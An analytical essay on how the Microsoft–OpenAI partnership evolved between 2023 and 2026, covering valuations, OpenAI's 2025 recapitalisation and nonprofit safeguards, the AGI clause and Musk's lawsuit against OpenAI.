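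Waters had reported a related argument in July 2023 in *An interview with AWS CEO Adam Selipsky on generative AI*, published under his byline. Selipsky, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said that Microsoft and OpenAI were not far ahead and that there would be choice and competition. He had a commercial reason to say so, since AWS competes with Microsoft's Azure. If he was right, though, Microsoft's special access to OpenAI was worth less than it appeared, and losing it would hurt less.

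Microsoft soon seemed to agree with at least part of this. *What if Microsoft let OpenAI go free*, published in The Economist the year after the firing, reported that Microsoft had been hedging its bets by adding models from Mistral, a French AI company, and others. Thill now argued that more openness would serve Microsoft's long-term interest, comparing OpenAI to a child leaving for college. A person quoted by Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, called the other partnerships "a safeguard" against both OpenAI's collapse and a new start-up producing something better. Microsoft would have faced the second risk even without the firing.

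By 2026 Microsoft had gone well beyond small models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats Microsoft's in-house Phi models, new superintelligence team, partnership with Anthropic and revised contract with OpenAI as parts of a single strategy. In June 2026 Sweezy reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was now building frontier models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI. The FT had expected Microsoft's in-house research to become more important, but mainly through small, specialised systems, so it was too cautious on this point.

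New contracts had also loosened the tie. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but its licence was no longer exclusive, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). In an FT report republished as The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company no longer had to worry about "the constant drama at OpenAI", adding, "We are dissociated." Microsoft had a reason to stress its distance at that moment, because the trial of Musk's lawsuit was just opening and Microsoft was a defendant.

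The financial evidence, however, suggests that Microsoft has not separated itself from OpenAI. In August 2026 Corden, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that about 70% of its AI revenue depended on OpenAI. Microsoft did not announce this figure, so it should be treated as approximate. But even if the true share were only half, Microsoft would still rely heavily on OpenAI.

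The two sets of evidence are compatible because Microsoft can depend on OpenAI in two ways. It needs models for its products, though it can now get them from several other sources. It also earns money from OpenAI, which pays for enormous amounts of computing, and better in-house models don't reduce that dependence. The FT's forecast was about the technology and has held up fairly well there, but the FT wrote much less about what would happen if OpenAI became one of Microsoft's most important customers.

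Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer three years before it first invested in the company. GeekWire described an internal presentation from August 2016 that called OpenAI a prime opportunity to win a high-profile customer for Azure and predicted a "halo effect" for Microsoft's new cloud service for AI chips. The FT used the same phrase in 2023, when it wrote that the firing had ended the halo effect.

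The FT was also right to doubt that any of Microsoft's alternatives would give it the same advantage it had gained by backing OpenAI early. That advantage did not last, and Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (May 2026) reported that the alliance had not been enough to keep Microsoft in first place.

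## Fundraising and restructuring from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Microsoft backed an investment round that valued OpenAI at $150bn, although Nadella had recently said that large language models were becoming "more of a commodity". In his Financial Times column *OpenAI feels competitors breathing down its neck*, Waters asked whether people would look back on the moment as the peak of the mania for generative AI.

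Less than two years after its launch, ChatGPT had 250mn weekly users, and OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate projected over a full year) had reached $3.6bn. Waters compared OpenAI, valued at $150bn, with Google, which was worth the same in 2006, when it had about $10bn of revenue and less than half of the search market. OpenAI reportedly expected $11bn of revenue in 2025, so its valuation was not absurd on sales alone. But Google was already making plenty of cash in 2006, while OpenAI was on course to burn more than $5bn in 2024 and, in Waters's view, had no functional business model.

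Waters's larger worry was that OpenAI had little to keep rivals out. It had cut its prices quickly, but other developers had cut theirs almost as fast. Google and Meta had huge audiences and ready-made advertising businesses. Apple had put ChatGPT on the iPhone, but only to answer questions that Apple's own models couldn't handle. Microsoft was diversifying, and open-source models had become good enough to compete for business customers. He acknowledged that OpenAI's newest models, one of which could reason through a problem in steps, might still bring surprises, but he thought anyone investing at a $150bn valuation would need "a strong stomach".

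Those investors have done well on paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 as $852bn. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7bn for the first quarter of that year, equivalent to $22.8bn a year, and its annualised revenue in July at $40bn. OpenAI's valuation in spring 2026 was about 37 times its annual revenue, slightly below the multiple of about 42 in October 2024, when Waters questioned the price. Most of the rise in valuation came from higher sales.

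Costs have risen too. Waters expected the computing needed to answer users' prompts to keep holding down OpenAI's margins. Sacra reports that this computing cost $8.4bn in 2025 and was projected to reach $14.1bn in 2026, leaving a gross margin of 33%. It also cites a September 2026 FT report that OpenAI expected to burn $278bn between 2026 and 2030. That averages almost $56bn a year, about 11 times the figure that worried Waters.

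He was also right about the competition. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's Lead Under Pressure as Rivals Start to Close the Gap* (late 2025, byline unconfirmed) reported that Google and Anthropic were putting OpenAI under its greatest pressure since ChatGPT's launch. The Week's *Is ChatGPT's AI crown slipping?* (2026) summarised another FT report, in which some of OpenAI's backers questioned its $852bn valuation. His column gave less indication of how long investors would keep covering OpenAI's losses.

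### Money that depended on a new structure

Waters did not mention OpenAI's nonprofit, which mattered a great deal to the investors he was warning. The Irish Times' *OpenAI ditches plan to convert to for-profit business* (2025), an FT report with no confirmed byline, explains that investors in two funding rounds could claw back cash if OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company stalled. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the second round, could instead cut its commitment by $10bn unless OpenAI completed the conversion in 2025. OpenAI had raised money on the understanding that its legal structure would change, so that structure had become a financial risk.

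None of Waters's confirmed articles from 2024 onwards covers the restructuring, Musk's lawsuit or the AGI clause. He may have written about them in FT articles whose online copies omit the byline.

The nearest candidate is *OpenAI is upping the ante massively*, a Financial Times opinion column from September 2025 whose byline is also unconfirmed. It put the planned capital spending from OpenAI's recent deals at about $1tn, much of it by partners. The chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100bn, but the first $10bn was not due until the first data centre was in place. The columnist asked who would be liable for the data centres if demand fell short, and mentioned the "messy overhaul of its corporate structure" only as one reason why OpenAI needed to look confident. Like Waters's 2024 column, it focused on whether OpenAI could earn enough to justify the investment and said little about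 who would control the company.

### From separation to recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business on its own, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working in areas such as health care, education and science. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* quotes OpenAI's argument that a successful business would leave the nonprofit "well funded, better sustained, and in a stronger position for the mission". The plan might well have made the nonprofit richer, but the nonprofit would have lost control of the technology it was founded to develop.

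Altman dropped the separation in May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The nonprofit would stay in control, but Refinitiv (2025), a financial data company, pointed out that OpenAI still intended to remove the limit on investors' profits.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, a stake OpenAI valued at about $135bn. Without the recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5%.

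*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the conversion and includes former OpenAI employees and legal scholars. The table summarizes the statement's findings.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
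|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30bn, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130bn, plus a warrant |
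| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

### Did the nonprofit keep control?

OpenAI says it did. When the company abandoned the separation, Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, said the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI. The Foundation chooses the company's directors. OpenAI also says that the stake and warrant position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, and it has announced a $25bn philanthropic commitment to curing diseases and to technical work on AI resilience.

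The Not For Private Gain coalition still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It credits the attorneys general, who obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on the campaign, has also argued that they won real safeguards.

The most important of these involves the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

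The Foundation also has a right to information about the company's research and models, and access to its employees, which addresses a weakness of the board that fired Altman. Senior executives must be available to the attorneys general at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights.

The safeguards are much weaker if the people responsible for them don't want to use them. When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The chair of the safety committee must come from outside the company's board, so only one person was then eligible. The other directors had to put the mission first when acting for the Foundation, but weigh it against shareholders' interests when acting for the company. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could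 do this consistently.

Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, the stakes announced in October 2025 gave shareholders other than the Foundation about 74% of the vote, enough to dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep. Without Microsoft they had only 47%, so Microsoft could have decided the result.

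Some decisions fall outside the safeguards. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example, since OpenAI might gain commercially by opposing a law that would serve its mission. The attorneys general required the company to adopt OpenAI's Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI did not put that promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition says the promise won't be legally binding unless it does.

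The dispute over money depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that ending the caps had transferred hundreds of billions of dollars away from the nonprofit. An invented example shows how this could be true even though the nonprofit's share of the equity rose from about 2% to 26%. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $500bn, and ignore the nonprofit's original 2%:

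- If OpenAI made $600bn of profit over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $100bn under the old rules. A 26% share would give it $156bn.
- If OpenAI made $5tn, the old rules would have given the nonprofit $4.5tn. A 26% share would give it $1.3tn, before any extra shares from the warrant.

The nonprofit is better off in the first case and much worse off in the second. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the real difference, because the company hasn't disclosed the details of its caps or the full terms of the warrant. But OpenAI can't easily dismiss the second case as unrealistic, because it defended the original cap by pointing to AGI's enormous potential value.

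The warrant could also affect safety. It would bring the Foundation more money only if the share price rose tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might make its safety committee more willing to approve a release.

### The end of the AGI clause

The recapitalisation also changed what would happen between OpenAI and Microsoft if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the contract. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Fortune (2025) called this a win for Microsoft, whose access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 would now include any AGI.

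Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end when OpenAI achieved AGI, but the clause no longer served its original purpose. Not For Private Gain noted that excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence had left OpenAI free not to commercialise it at all, if that was best for humanity. Now that Microsoft was entitled to use AGI, OpenAI could no longer make that choice alone.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its exclusive licence. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a total that neither company disclosed. Ars Technica reported that these payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which meant that reaching AGI would no longer affect them. The companies had agreed six months earlier on a panel to verify AGI, but the new terms seem to have left it little to decide.

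### Musk's lawsuit

The new contract came as the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland, California. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose and wanted the court to remove Altman. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he also sought more than $130bn. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk had donated $38m, which he said OpenAI had obtained by deceiving him. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of trust, and The Irish Times reported that a defeat would jeopardise Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

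In opening arguments, Steven Molo, for Musk, told the jury that "the defendants stole a charity". William Savitt, for OpenAI, answered that Musk "didn't get his way" and had wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way.”* described a key exhibit, an email from Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, showing that Musk had seen options for a for-profit company. The email fits OpenAI's account of the founders' arguments in 2017 and weakens Musk's claim to have been deceived. It doesn't show that OpenAI was entitled to convert, since a charity doesn't owe duties only to its donors. Musk gave up any claim to personal damages and pledged any award to OpenAI's nonprofit.

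The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reported that the case ended on procedural grounds, so the verdict does not establish that OpenAI had honoured its charitable purpose. But Altman kept his job and the October 2025 structure survived. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Going public would give new shareholders a say in whether the directors chosen by the Foundation keep their seats.
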